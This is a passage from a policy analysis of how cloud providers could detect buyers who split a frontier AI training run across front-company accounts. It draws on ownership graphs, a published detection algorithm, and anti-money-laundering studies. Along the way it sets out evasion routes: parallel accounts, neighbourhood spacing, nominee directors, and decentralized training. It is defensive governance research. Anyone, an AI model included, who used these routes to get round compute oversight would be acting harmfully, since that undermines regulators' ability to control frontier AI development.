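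Their system instead starts from one party and collects everyone within three steps. A party that has dealt with more than 40 others can be in this neighborhood, but it doesn't bring in all its contacts. The system also drops supplementary links, such as shared accounts, if their weight is below 0.01. A compute provider could start from each large customer in the same way. A wrong link would then add some unrelated parties to the neighborhood, but it couldn't add an entire distant group. However, a buyer could keep its accounts out of the same neighborhood by placing them more than three steps apart.

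### What a provider knows that a register doesn't

Company records show who is supposed to be behind a customer. The provider also knows which bank account or card pays the customer's bill, which phone number receives its security codes, which devices and internet addresses its staff use, and which logins can access its files. Two companies with no common director may still have the same engineer starting jobs on both accounts.

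Login, device and payment records make up for weaknesses in ownership data. A buyer can arrange separate directors for 30 companies before opening any accounts, but must then keep 30 teams, devices and payment routes apart throughout the run, and one careless login can reveal the connection. Ownership data is available before the customer uses any chips, and it can connect accounts whose technical staff are separate. Of the papers that Deprez and colleagues reviewed, 18 built more than one network, for example by linking the same entities through different relationships.

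The AUSTRAC system combined money transfers with shared accounts, agents and locations. Savage and colleagues measured the strength of such a link by how much of the shared item's use belongs to the two parties. For parties p and q and a piece of evidence e, such as a bank account,

w = [n(p,e) ÷ d_e] × [n(q,e) ÷ (d_e − n(p,e))]

where n is the number of transactions that connect a party to the evidence and d_e is the total number involving it. If Alder and Birch have each made five of the ten payments from an account, the weight is 5/10 × 5/5 = 0.5. If the account belongs to a reseller that has made ten payments for each of 100 customers, the weight for any two of them is about 0.0001. As with busy directors, widely shared items count for little.

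When several items connect the same pair, Savage and colleagues use the strongest one instead of adding them up. This would suit a provider dealing with formation agents, which often sell an address, a director and a phone number as a package. Adding the three would treat one purchase from one agent as three independent clues. But using only the strongest item also means that independent evidence, such as a shared device and a shared owner, counts no more than the stronger of the two. A provider could use the strongest item within each type of evidence and add across types, as long as it treats the agent's package as one type.

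Another option is to apply simple rules to customer profiles. *Designing a relational model to identify relationships between suspicious customers* uses seven rules to infer family, business and common-owner relationships from details such as surname and address. The study tested the rules on a 10% sample of 1,000 software-generated customers, so its results are weak evidence of how the rules would perform on real customers, especially those who supply false details.

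### Adding up the compute

Once the provider has clusters, it adds up what each cluster's members use over a common period. Counting chips alone can be misleading. If Alder rents 900 H100s for 100 days and Birch rents 800 for the next 100, they never have more than 900 at once, but they use about 4.1 million chip-hours, the same as if they had rented at the same time. A developer can train a model this way by saving it partly trained on one account and continuing on another. The provider should therefore calculate both the highest simultaneous capacity and total chip-hours, first converting different chips to operations or TPP.

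A cluster that exceeds the limit goes to a human reviewer, as groups flagged by the Australian system go to intelligence analysts. That system merges neighborhoods of different customers when they overlap heavily, so that analysts don't receive the same group several times. The reviewer of a compute cluster needs the original records as well as the total: Ortega's stakes in both holding companies, the evidence that the two Linds are one man, and the number of other companies he directs. With these, the reviewer might accept Alder and Birch as one declared corporate group, ask Cedar about its director, and remove Dogwood because Novak works for a law firm with 41 clients. Removing Dogwood could be a mistake, so the provider should keep the link on file in case it later finds that Cedar and Dogwood share a payment account.

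## Analyses of whether a split training run can be detected

A cluster's combined chip count doesn't show whether the chips are training one model, since thirty subsidiaries of a conglomerate might have thirty unrelated uses for them. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) instead look at which computing jobs could be pieces of a single run. They reason from stated assumptions and present two algorithms, but they didn't run either on a provider's records.

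They consider three ways to avoid a compute threshold. A buyer can split training across accounts that run one after another, each continuing from the partly trained model the last one produced. It can run the accounts side by side and have them exchange updates. Or it can disguise training as something else, such as a weather simulation.

### What the method assumes

Seferis and Fist make five assumptions:

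1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can host the training of a frontier model.
2. Providers can record each job's hardware, running time, network traffic and energy use without reading the customer's code or data.
3. Providers can run a know-your-customer scheme.
4. Providers may report large jobs and their owners to each other or to a central regulator, using identifiers in place of legal names.
5. A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months.

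The time limit matters because the method aims only to slow a buyer down. If the buyer can avoid detection only by taking three years or more, Seferis and Fist count that as "effectively safe", since the rest of the field will have advanced by then.

The assumption about recording jobs has the best support. For *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), on which the method builds, Heim, Fist and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and found that they often collect such data already. Providers keep billing records, and they also measure power use and network traffic to keep the machines working properly. A provider sees less when it rents out bare machines and the customer installs all the software, although the provider still controls the network.

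The know-your-customer assumption is weaker. Seferis and Fist write that providers already have to verify customers' identities, but the Commerce Department's 2024 rule was only a proposal. The customer data they list are names, billing addresses, card details, internet addresses and device identifiers. The list doesn't include owners or directors, so a provider could satisfy this assumption and still know only the nominal customer.

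### From one job to a customer's total

The first algorithm sorts jobs into "training", "potentially training" and "non-training". If the customer declares a job as training, the provider accepts that. Otherwise, the provider compares the job's total operations, operations per second, and connection speed between machines with set limits. A job that reaches all three limits counts as training, one that reaches one or two counts as potentially training, and one that reaches none counts as non-training.

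Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 total operations, a hundredth of the figure in the revoked executive order, because the pieces of a split run are smaller than the whole. They argue that a customer can't evade this test by disguising a job, because the customer can add fake activity but can't remove the operations that training requires.

The drawback is that large jobs of other kinds get flagged too. Seferis and Fist accept this, partly because few companies can pay for a frontier run. But at the prices used earlier, 10^24 operations cost only about $1.4 million, which far more companies can afford.

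The second algorithm takes all of one customer's jobs that might be training. For every period between the start of the earliest job and the end of the latest, it adds up the jobs that follow one another, then the jobs that run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data, and then both kinds together. If any sum reaches the legal limit on operations or a limit on speed, the provider inspects the customer.

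Seferis and Fist would set the speed limit so low that a frontier model would take at least three or four years to train below it. For 10^26 operations over three years, that gives

10^26 ÷ (3 × 365 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 1.06 × 10^18 operations per second

or about 2,700 H100s at 40% of their peak.

This speed limit lets a provider catch purely sequential splitting without knowing that the accounts belong together. Suppose a buyer runs 29,000 H100s on one account for a week, then moves to the next. No account comes near 10^26 operations, but each runs at about eleven times the speed limit. If the buyer slows down enough to stay under the limit, using one account at a time, the training run takes more than three years. Heim and colleagues also recommend measuring speed for this reason.

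Accounts that run side by side are harder. Here are the 30 accounts from the original example, each with 1,000 H100s for 100 days:

| | One account | All 30 together | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total operations | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.03 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Operations per second | 4.0 × 10^17 | 1.2 × 10^19 | 1.06 × 10^18 |

Each account passes 10^24 operations, so the first algorithm marks its job as potentially training. The second algorithm then evaluates the accounts as 30 separate customers. Each has used about 3% of the permitted operations and is running at 37% of the permitted speed, so the algorithm classifies all 30 as benign.

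### Where the customer's identity comes from

The second algorithm takes a customer ID and a list of that customer's jobs, and adds only within that ID. It will flag the 30 accounts if the provider has put them under one ID and they exchange enough data, but it never compares accounts under different IDs. Seferis and Fist conclude that the method works against buyers who use several accounts or providers, but no step in it establishes that two IDs belong to one buyer. They assume that link, which an ownership graph would have to supply. Reporting jobs under anonymous identifiers helps only if the buyer has the same identifier everywhere.

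Heim and colleagues call for robust ways to link cloud accounts to particular people and entities, and give split training runs as one reason. They also say that a customer can fake much of the identity information, but would find it very difficult or impossible to alter the record of what hardware it used and for how long. The provider can therefore trust the usage figures it adds up much more than the names it uses to group them.

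Audits have the same weakness. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes checking allocation logs and billing records to establish how much compute a cloud provider has supplied each customer over time. It notes that providers would probably need to share information, since a customer could use several at once. But an auditor who adds up compute by customer also needs to know which customers are really the same buyer.

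*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) instead assumes that a single actor may be coordinating all of a cloud provider's customers. Front companies can't get around this assumption, and it makes sense for a treaty between governments that distrust each other, but it is too broad for everyday use. A large provider's customers could easily exceed 10^26 operations between them, so the provider would still need some way to decide which jobs belong together.

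### What ownership and data traffic add to each other

The provider can use ownership to choose which customers to analyze together. In the six-customer example, it would run the second algorithm on Alder and Birch as if they were one customer, because Ortega controls both, and then again with Cedar and Dogwood included. This also saves work, because the provider can start with traffic between customers that share an owner or representative.

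The reviewer can then test the suspicion by checking traffic between the two companies. Large data transfers between Birch and Cedar throughout their jobs are much better evidence of a joint run than a director they share with three other companies. If they run at the same time but exchange no data, they probably have separate projects, and the reviewer can give the shared director less weight.

Traffic could also expose a customer that the ownership graph misses, such as Fir. If Fir's machines keep exchanging data with Alder's inside the provider's network, the provider can see this traffic regardless of who owns Fir. Once data leaves the network, the provider sees how much went out, when, and to what address, but the address may not identify a customer.

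Seferis and Fist propose setting the threshold for suspicious traffic by multiplying the size of a frontier model by the expected number of updates during training, then lowering the result by a few orders of magnitude for safety. A model with 500 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), stored in two bytes each, takes up one terabyte. Sending a full copy for each of 100,000 updates would produce about 100,000 terabytes of traffic, which no provider would overlook.

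Reducing the data a thousandfold would leave 100 terabytes, or one terabyte a day over 100 days. Seferis and Fist think this would still be detectable, and that the regular timing of the exchanges would help reveal them. Their view seems optimistic on volume alone, because a customer with 1,000 chips might well send out a terabyte of results and backups a day. Timing is a better clue, and a provider that already suspects a common owner has a reason to check it.

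### Recognizing a training job

A provider could shorten its list of suspects by showing that some of the flagged jobs aren't training. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that identified AI jobs across ten model designs with 95% accuracy, but they doubt that such results would hold in a commercial data center, because the researchers who got them mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a small range of hardware. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

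Later work has improved on this in the laboratory. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 in 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Its classifier separated training from non-AI work and from inference (the use of a finished model) with 97% accuracy on models it hadn't seen. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) instead uses readings always available from Nvidia's management software, so collecting them doesn't slow the customer's job.

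These results are encouraging for one chip or one job. To identify a split purchase, however, a provider needs to know whether two jobs in different accounts are training the same model, which these results don't show.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for governance as developers get more capability from compute spent while a model is in use. Seferis and Fist's classifier is less affected because it relies mainly on size and speed. It would flag a very large inference job as potential training and leave a human to decide which it is.

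### How many providers a buyer would need

Heim and colleagues named nine leading "hyperscalers", the largest data center operators, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba and Tencent. That is consistent with Seferis and Fist's assumption of fewer than ten capable providers. But a buyer who splits a run doesn't need a provider that can host all of it.

Much smaller providers can host the pieces of a split run. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated that the world's AI compute equals 15.7 million H100s and that even the largest data centers each hold less than 2% of it. The example's 30,000 chips are about 0.2% of that total, and a single account's 1,000 chips are less than 0.01%. The assumption that there are fewer than ten providers may still hold for those that could take a whole frontier run, but it is hard to believe for those with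 1,000 chips to rent.

Heim and colleagues separately argue that splitting a training run across providers is impractical. The next generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as existing ones. If regulators set the threshold slightly above what existing models used, a buyer would need more than ten providers to stay below it at each one. Finding that many with enough capacity would be difficult, and doing so unnoticed would be even harder.

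This is persuasive for a buyer who wants to get a full generation ahead, but a buyer who wants only twice the threshold needs three providers. The 10^26 threshold has also fallen behind the frontier. Figures in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* imply that xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations. A buyer would need six providers to match that while staying below 10^26 at each.

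The argument also assumes that each provider recognizes all of the buyer's accounts as one customer. If a provider can't, the buyer can open many accounts there and may not need a second provider. Like Seferis and Fist's algorithm, the ten-provider barrier therefore depends on linking the buyer's accounts.

More efficient training lowers the barrier further. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold a year. After three years, matching a model that once took 10^26 operations to train would take about 3.7 × 10^24, slightly more than one of the 30 accounts delivers in 100 days. They recommend reviewing the thresholds regularly, and at that rate a review every few years would be too infrequent.

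### Training across distant sites

Seferis and Fist concede that their method would fail if the parts of a frontier run could train with almost no communication between them. They considered the danger remote because the decentralized runs they cite trained models with at most a billion parameters on four servers, but developers have since carried out much larger decentralized runs.

Some of this progress comes from companies that connect their own data centers. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two sites about 1,000 kilometers apart and kept more than 96% of the speed it achieved at one site. Epoch AI judged it feasible to spread a run 100 times the size of Grok 4's training run over 23 sites, given a dedicated fiber network. Limits on power and cooling were pushing the largest clusters beyond single data centers by November 2026, according to *Power and cooling limits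 push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026).

A front company is unlikely to have its own fiber network, so these projects are weak evidence of what one could do. But they do weaken one of the simplest rules from Seferis and Fist, who wanted to treat any training job that exchanges data with the outside world as suspicious because training normally happens in one place. As more developers train across several sites, that rule will flag more legitimate jobs.

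Runs over ordinary internet connections are closer to a buyer's situation. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats them as a separate governance problem because they can lack a central point of control. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that at least 70 participants trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. It performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster and released in 2023. In *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026), two smaller models with 7 and 9 billion parameters matched counterparts trained in one place.

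Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so Covenant-72B needed about 4.8 × 10^23 operations. That is about 1/200 of the 10^26 threshold and 1/1,000 of the compute used to train Grok 4. Epoch AI found that the compute used in decentralized runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, against fivefold for frontier models, but still thought decentralized runs were unlikely to catch up this decade. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) is less reassuring, as it reports a simulation in which distributed training could exceed the compute limits in one proposed agreement.

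Epoch AI based its forecast mainly on how much compute a loose network of volunteers and small companies could gather. It considered frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible, with some loss of quality. A buyer who can spend $140 million on rented chips can gather compute more easily, so the forecast is less reassuring about split purchases than about volunteer projects. On the other hand, the participants in Covenant-72B still exchanged updates throughout the run. That leaves a provider with less traffic to find, but still more than the almost communication-free training that would defeat Seferis and Fist's method.

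### Thorough checks on a few customers

If traffic becomes a weaker clue, the provider has to rely more on knowing who its customers are. Heim and colleagues think this is manageable because very few customers rent enough compute to train a frontier model, and most of those are large corporations. A provider could investigate these customers in depth, as banks do with high-risk clients, and even commission intelligence reports on their beneficial owners. Customers who rent only a few chips wouldn't need the same scrutiny.

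Splitting makes detection harder because it turns one very large customer into many medium-sized ones. To catch the buyer in the example, the provider would have to investigate customers with 1,000 H100s, which may be a much longer list than Heim and colleagues had in mind. But each of those accounts pays nearly $5 million over 100 days, so an investigation costing $20,000 (an invented but plausible figure) would add about 0.4% to the bill. For a customer with 100 chips it would add about 4%, and the provider would have many more such customers to investigate.

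Thorough checks could therefore cover purchases of much less compute than a frontier run needs without unreasonable expense. It is less certain that they would identify the real buyer. Heim and colleagues point to websites that claim to use AI to generate convincing photographs of fake identity cards, and they expect that forgers could do the same with company documents. An investigator who only collects paperwork might therefore spend the $20,000 and still identify only the nominee.

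## What studies of company and financial records found

Seferis and Fist never tested their algorithms on a provider's records. The evidence on shared owners and representatives comes from research on finding money launderers, tax evaders and corrupt government suppliers. A good test for a compute provider would take thousands of companies, some of them secretly controlled by the same person, and count how many of these hidden groups an ownership graph finds and how many unrelated companies it wrongly includes. The published studies each do only part of this. Some contain no honest companies, others look for suspicious individuals instead of groups, and most of the performance figures come from payment networks.

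### What made a factoring client risky

A supplier waiting three months for €100,000 might sell the invoice to a factoring company for €97,000 today, and the customer then pays the factoring company the full sum. Two companies with the same owner can use this to launder money. One invoices the other for goods that don't exist, the factoring company buys the invoice with clean money, and the second company pays the factoring company with the proceeds of a crime. Factoring companies therefore have good reason to care whether the buyer and seller share an owner.

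Fronzetti Colladon and Remondi used 19 months of data from a factoring company that operated mainly in Italy. They built four networks, based on economic sectors, geography, transaction amounts and tacit links, according to a review by Deprez and colleagues. They then used measures of a client's position in a network to predict its risk profile.

Two common network measures are degree, the number of direct links a client has, and betweenness, which counts how often the client lies on the shortest path between two others. A trader who is the only connection between a group of builders and a group of food wholesalers has high betweenness, even with just two links.

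The riskiest clients handled larger or more frequent operations and were on the edge of the transaction network. They also mediated between economic sectors and operated in riskier countries or Italian regions. The size of an operation would not help a compute provider detect a buyer who had split an order to keep each part small. A position on the edge of the network might be a better clue because front companies have few real business partners, although the same is true of start-ups.

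None of these predictors is a shared owner or representative. Fronzetti Colladon and Remondi used the tacit links separately, for visual inspection by an analyst. Their summary of the results gives no figure for how often this inspection works, or how often an honest client ends up in a suspicious-looking cluster. Visual methods usually lack such figures. Deprez and colleagues found that the visualization tools in the most-cited papers were mostly meant for use after suspicion had arisen, and that none came with a measurement of how well it detected laundering. The tacit-link study therefore supports using these links to help an investigator, but does not show how well they would work as an automatic alarm.

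### Finding directors who lend their names

Corporate service providers in the Netherlands supply directors and addresses to clients, many of them foreign, and need a license to do so. The number of licensed providers fell from 192 in October 2013 to 103 in January 2020 as the rules grew stricter, and anecdotal reports suggested that unlicensed providers were taking over some of the business. Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues tried to count the unlicensed providers.

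The researchers started with Orbis data on about 1.4 million directors and dropped everyone with only one or two posts, which left 36,543. Among these they identified 909 people and firms in the licensed industry as known examples. They described every director by 48 indicators, including how many companies the director managed, what share of those companies used the same address, and how many had foreign owners.

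The main method represents each director as a point in a 48-dimensional space. It lists the 100 directors nearest to each of the 909 known examples and flags anyone who appears on at least three of these lists. This produced 3,830 names, of which 886 were already licensed, leaving 2,944 candidates.

The team checked 100 randomly chosen candidates by hand. A research assistant looked through sources such as websites, LinkedIn profiles and court cases and rated each candidate on a five-point scale, where a four or five counted as a provider. Two of the authors reviewed the ratings. To find out how many providers the method had missed, the team also fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating probabilities, to the same indicators. They deliberately set a low cutoff and checked 100 of the new names it produced.

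| | Nearest neighbors | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Unlicensed candidates | 2,944 | 3,677 new ones |
| Checked by hand | 100 | 100 |
| Judged to be unlicensed providers | 11 | 1 |
| Estimated number in the whole list (95% interval) | 161–572 | 9–199 |

Of the 200 candidates, 12 (6%) proved correct. Combining the two lists, the team estimated that there were 402 unlicensed providers (95% interval: 212 to 668), or about 31% of all providers.

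The better list had a hit rate of 11%, roughly 12 times what random picking would have achieved. This comparison relies on the team's estimate that the list contains about 330 unlicensed providers, which is less than 1% of all the unlicensed directors in the data. The team chose loose settings on purpose because they wanted to estimate the size of the industry, and for that, missing a provider was worse than flagging an innocent director. They point out that an investigator with limited resources could demand a closer match.

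What counts as a hit is less certain. The ratings are the researchers' own judgments from public sources, and no regulator audited the directors. The team couldn't decide about roughly a fifth of the cases and didn't count them as providers. Excluding them from the total would raise the rate on the first list to about 14%.

The known examples aren't entirely independent of the method either. The team included 261 of the 909 because many of their companies shared addresses and directors with licensed firms, which is close to what the indicators measure. When the team left those 261 out, 86% of the flagged directors were still on the list, so the overlap didn't matter much.

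The Dutch method is hard for a compute provider to use mainly because it finds a type of person, while the provider wants to find a common buyer. The study's estimated 402 unlicensed providers manage 2,414 companies, which have 1,622 separate owners, or about one and a half companies per owner. (The study counts a company with no recorded owner as its own owner, so the true number of owners may be smaller.) If Maeve Keane is a director for hire and sits on the boards of two of a compute provider's customers, those customers probably have different owners.

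About half of the Dutch directors with more than 30 companies were licensed service providers, compared with about one in 100 of those with three. A compute provider that finds the same name on two customers' boards can therefore learn a lot from how many other boards the person sits on. But the unlicensed directors had only 7.9 companies on average, against 19.7 for licensed ones. Under the 1/(k − 1) weighting, someone with eight companies contributes a link of 0.14 and someone with 20 contributes 0.05. The weighting would therefore discount links through unlicensed nominees less, although most of their clients are unrelated.

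The study also initially excluded the 97% of directors who held only one or two posts, because they are hard to tell from freelancers. The team later extrapolated to this group and estimated that it contained between 820 and 1,645 additional unlicensed directors. A buyer who appointed a different person to each of 30 front companies would be using only directors from this group, whom the team never checked.

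### Shell companies with nothing in common

In Mexico, Nicolás-Carlock and Luna-Pla studied two sets of companies already known to be shell companies. In the state of Puebla, 90 of them had received $26 million from 53 government agencies between 2015 and 2018, and in Guanajuato, 138 had received $23 million from 33 agencies between 2014 and 2019. Linking the companies through the people they shared produced small groups and single companies. The single companies, which shared nobody with any other company in the data, did the most financial damage overall. Larger groups did not clearly take more money. The money received did correlate with "favoritism", a score for how strongly agencies preferred a supplier, but two-thirds of that score is the supplier's share of spending, so this is nearly true by construction.

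Some groups still mattered a great deal. The largest in Guanajuato had nine companies. Excluding single companies, its contracts with one set of agencies accounted for about half of the remaining money. An investigator starting from any of the nine could have found the other eight through the people they shared.

The same investigator could not have used ownership data to get from one of the single companies to another. It is hard to say how serious this failure is. Some of the single companies may have belonged to separate, unconnected fraudsters. Others may only look unconnected because the researchers had to piece together incomplete records from several sources, which may lack the administrators who link them. Telling these cases apart would require knowing who was really behind each company, and the tax authority's list established only that they were shells.

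The Mexican data includes no innocent companies, so it can't show how many the method would flag. Honest suppliers in Puebla presumably share accountants, relatives and lawyers too. If groups of nine linked in this way are common among them, finding such a group is weak evidence of wrongdoing.

Registration dates might also be useful. Groups of more than three companies tended to date from around the start of the contracting period, while some single companies dated from the 1990s. A compute provider could look more closely at several linked customers all created within the same few months. However, the researchers caution that the peaks in company creation seem to reflect how the original investigators collected the contracts.

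### A shared owner whose companies also trade

Tax authorities have used common ownership more directly, to detect shifted profits. A company in a high-tax region can sell goods too cheaply to a sister company in a low-tax one, so the profit appears where the tax is lower. Neither company looks odd by itself, and the sale looks ordinary unless the inspector knows they share an owner.

*Mining suspicious tax evasion groups in big data* turns this into a search rule. A program starts with a transaction between two companies and follows each company's chain of relationships. If both chains lead to the same party, it marks the group as suspicious. *ATTENet* uses a similar network of companies and related persons, but trains a model to recognize the suspicious groups. Common ownership is also the first rule in *Designing a relational model to identify relationships between suspicious customers*,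 the bank study that used computer-generated customers.

The most informative result comes from *TED* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which used two Chinese tax datasets with hand-labelled companies. It measured how often the network neighbors of tax-evading companies had also evaded tax, and found that the answer depends on how a neighbor is defined. The simple definitions each required only one kind of link to the evader, which could be sharing a person with it, trading with it, or dealing in the same item. *TED* compared these with more specific patterns designed with experienced tax officers, such as two companies that trade with each other and have the same investor.

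Neighbors under the specific patterns were between three and about 70 times as likely to be evaders as neighbors under the simple definitions. The first simple definition, two companies with a person in common, is essentially the tacit link. So the study suggests that a shared person is a weak signal by itself, but a much stronger one when the two companies also do business together.

The range from three to 70 covers every combination of pattern and simple definition, so it doesn't show how much a transaction adds to, say, one shared director. The improvement is also a ratio, so its practical value depends on how common evaders were to begin with. If one in 1,000 of the companies that share a person with an evader were evaders themselves, a 70-fold improvement would raise that to 7%, and the other 93% would still be innocent. The patterns' success is not very surprising, because this kind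 of evasion consists of a transaction between related companies, and tax officers designed the patterns to match it.

Xu and colleagues built a model around the patterns. It beat the best earlier method by 8.5% on the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of evaders found. They applied the model in a Chinese tax bureau's risk management system, so it came closer to real use than most of this research.

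Front companies in a split purchase don't need to trade with each other, and a careful buyer would make sure they don't. For a compute provider, the closest equivalent to a trade between two customers is data traffic between their machines. The Chinese results suggest that a shared director combined with regular traffic is a promising signal, but how many ordinary cloud customers share both a director and a data connection can't be determined from a tax inspector's records.

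### Tests on payments

Most research on networks and money laundering is about payments. Deprez and colleagues listed how the most-cited studies construct their networks. Of those studies, only the one by Fronzetti Colladon and Remondi uses shared owners as a link, and most of the others connect accounts through transactions. A high accuracy figure for "network analytics" therefore almost certainly comes from a study of payments.

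Some of this work is about splitting, at least. Smurfing is the version of structuring in which a criminal sends money through many helpers, each moving a small part of it. Deprez, Baesens and colleagues (2025), in *GARG-AML against Smurfing*, give each account a score for how closely its surroundings resemble this pattern. Suppose account A pays B, C and D, and each of them pays E. In pure smurfing, all the middle accounts deal with E and none of them deal with each other. For a case with one destination, the score is

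score = share of possible links between the middle accounts and E − share of possible links among the middle accounts

Here all three links to E exist and none of the three possible links among B, C and D do, so the score is 1 − 0 = 1. If B and C also pay each other, one of those three possible links exists and the score falls to 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. An investigator can see why an account scored highly, which is an advantage over many machine-learning methods.

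A buyer who funds 30 front companies, all renting from the same provider, creates the same pattern, with money going from one source to 30 accounts and then to one destination. A bank that held all the accounts might notice this. The provider sees only the second half, in which 30 customers pay their bills, which looks like ordinary business. To see the first half, it would need the banks' help or the ownership records.

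Such methods are often tested on artificial data. GARG-AML's tests used simulated networks and simulated bank payments published by IBM, the larger set with more than two million accounts. Three of the seven earlier smurfing studies in its comparison used records from a Czech bank with about 11,000 accounts. None of the accounts were labelled as laundering, so the researchers inserted suspicious patterns and searched for them. Another study started with a real network of 18 million accounts, reduced it to 21,000, and reported only the program's running time. Finding inserted patterns is a fair test of the software, but it doesn't show that criminals behave that way.

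Deprez and colleagues compared methods on two datasets. One had 203,769 real Bitcoin transactions, of which 4,545 were labelled "illicit". The other had 500,000 simulated payments from the same IBM collection, of which 1,356 were labelled as laundering. The table gives the share of each method's flags that were correct when it flagged the 1% of transactions it ranked as most suspicious.

| Method | Bitcoin | Simulated payments |
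|---|---|---|
| Trained on labelled cases, transaction details only | 87% | 2.1% |
| Trained on labelled cases, with network position (node2vec) | 97% | 2.1% |
| Trained on labelled cases, graph attention network | 100% | 0.1% |
| Outlier search without labels, transaction details only | 0% | 4.2% |
| Outlier search without labels, with network position (DeepWalk) | 0.5% | 5.5% |

Node2vec and DeepWalk summarize a transaction's position in the network by taking random walks from it, and a graph attention network learns how much weight to give each neighbor. On the Bitcoin data, adding network information raised a good result to a nearly perfect one, but so few transactions were flagged that they included only about 18% of the illicit ones. On the simulated payments, network information did not improve the trained methods, and the most sophisticated model failed almost completely. Laundering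 made up about 0.9% of the payments in the simulated test data, so a 2.1% rate of laundering among flagged payments is only a little over twice what random picking would achieve.

The last two rows matter most for a provider that has no examples to learn from. An outlier search looks for transactions that differ from the rest. It did a little better than the trained methods on the simulated payments, but it found almost nothing on the Bitcoin network, where real criminals had made the transactions. Deprez and colleagues think this is probably because real criminals try to look average and the simulated ones don't. They warn that synthetic data can give overly optimistic results. That warning fits the outlier searches better than the trained methods, which did much worse on the simulated payments than on the Bitcoin network.

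The choice of performance measure can also make a method look better than it is. Some papers in the review reported only accuracy, the share of all cases classified correctly. Since just 0.27% of the simulated payments were laundering, a program that flagged nothing would be 99.7% accurate.

### The shortage of confirmed cases

All of these results depend on someone having identified the bad cases. Investigators can examine only a small fraction of a bank's customers, so most datasets label uncaught launderers as innocent. Deprez and colleagues describe this as a problem of positive and unlabelled data, because an innocent label means only that nobody has found any wrongdoing.

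This distorts measured performance in both directions. Suppose a bank has 60 launderers among its customers and investigators have caught 20 of them. A method flags 100 customers, including ten of the 20 caught launderers and five of the 40 uncaught ones.

| | As measured | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flags that are right | 10 of 100 (10%) | 15 of 100 (15%) |
| Share of launderers found | 10 of 20 (50%) | 15 of 60 (25%) |

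Testing a detection method against known cases understates how often its flags are right and overstates the share of criminals it finds. Overstating that share is more dangerous for a regulator, and the error is likely to be large if the criminals who get caught are the careless ones. A model trained on careless criminals also learns to treat careful ones as normal. Old cases also become less useful if launderers respond to new rules. *The effect of anti-money laundering policies* (Gerbrands, Unger and colleagues, 2022) examines that possibility in Dutch data.

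None of the studies that used ownership links had a full set of confirmed cases, so each used a substitute. The Mexican team used an official list of shell companies, and the Chinese team used labels from tax inspections. The Dutch team started with no confirmed unlicensed providers, so it used licensed ones, assuming that the two would look alike.

A compute provider could apply the Dutch idea to its own customers. Many corporate groups openly rent chips through several subsidiaries, which gives the provider confirmed cases of one buyer with several accounts. It could remove the declared relationships from its files, build the ownership graph from outside records, and count how many of the groups the graph reconnects. This would be an easy test of name matching and of the company registers, and a provider that failed it could not expect to find a buyer who was hiding. Passing would prove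 much less, since declared subsidiaries don't try to look independent. Paying a few people to open accounts through real front companies would be a harder and probably more useful test.

It is also important to check customers that the graph did *not* flag. The Dutch team did this with its second sample, and the single hit in that sample is why the estimate includes providers that the main method missed. A similar check would be less likely to succeed for a compute provider. Suppose 30 of its 5,000 customers belong to one buyer and the graph has connected none of them. A random check of 100 customers would have about a 45% chance of including at least one of the 30, and the reviewer would still have to recognize it as a front.

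### Fewer customers and larger purchases

A compute provider would have much less data to learn from than these researchers had. The Dutch team could use 48 indicators because it had 909 examples and more than 36,000 directors. A provider with 5,000 customers and a few dozen declared groups could easily fit a 48-indicator model to coincidences in its records. It would do better with a few simple rules that it can explain, such as a common majority owner, or a shared director together with regular data traffic.

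However, the provider can examine each flagged customer much more closely. Each of the 30 accounts in the compute example pays nearly $5 million in 100 days, whereas the shell companies received about $290,000 each in Puebla and $170,000 each in Guanajuato over several years. An outside researcher with a list of 2,944 Dutch directors can only check a sample by web search, but a provider with 40 flagged customers of that size can ask each for documents, call the director, and refuse to rent out the chips until it gets an answer. A method that is right one time in nine, like the better of the Dutch lists, could therefore be workable for a provider.

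Large or frequent operations were a sign of risk in factoring, but a compute buyer who knows the provider's review threshold will choose a size just below it. If the threshold is 1,000 H100s, an account with 950 may therefore be more suspicious than one with 3,000, particularly if several linked customers are all just short of 1,000. Bank investigators look for runs of $9,000 deposits for the same reason.

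Detecting only some of the activity also helps more against a split training run than against laundering. A launderer who loses ten of 30 payments can still spend the other 20. If a developer loses ten of 30 accounts at the start of a run, it has two-thirds of the chips left, so a 100-day run takes 150 days, and the provider can keep looking for the other accounts during that time.

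## How easily an owner can be hidden

An ownership graph can include only people who appear in some record. The provider could link Alder to Birch because both companies' records led to Ines Ortega. A buyer with $140 million to spend on compute can pay other people to appear in the records instead.

The main kinds of concealment damage the graph in different places:

| Method | What the graph loses | What may still reveal the buyer | What the provider can ask for |
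|---|---|---|---|
| Nominee owner or director | The line from the real owner to the company | Who funds the company and who instructs its staff | The source of the money, and a signed statement of whom the nominee acts for |
| Long chain across borders | Any line that runs through a country with closed records | Money or engineers coming from the parent | An ownership chart with an official extract for each layer |
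| False or missing filing | The true line, sometimes with a false one in its place | Conflicts between the filing, the bank details and the logins | Proof of identity, and the bank's confirmation of who holds the account |
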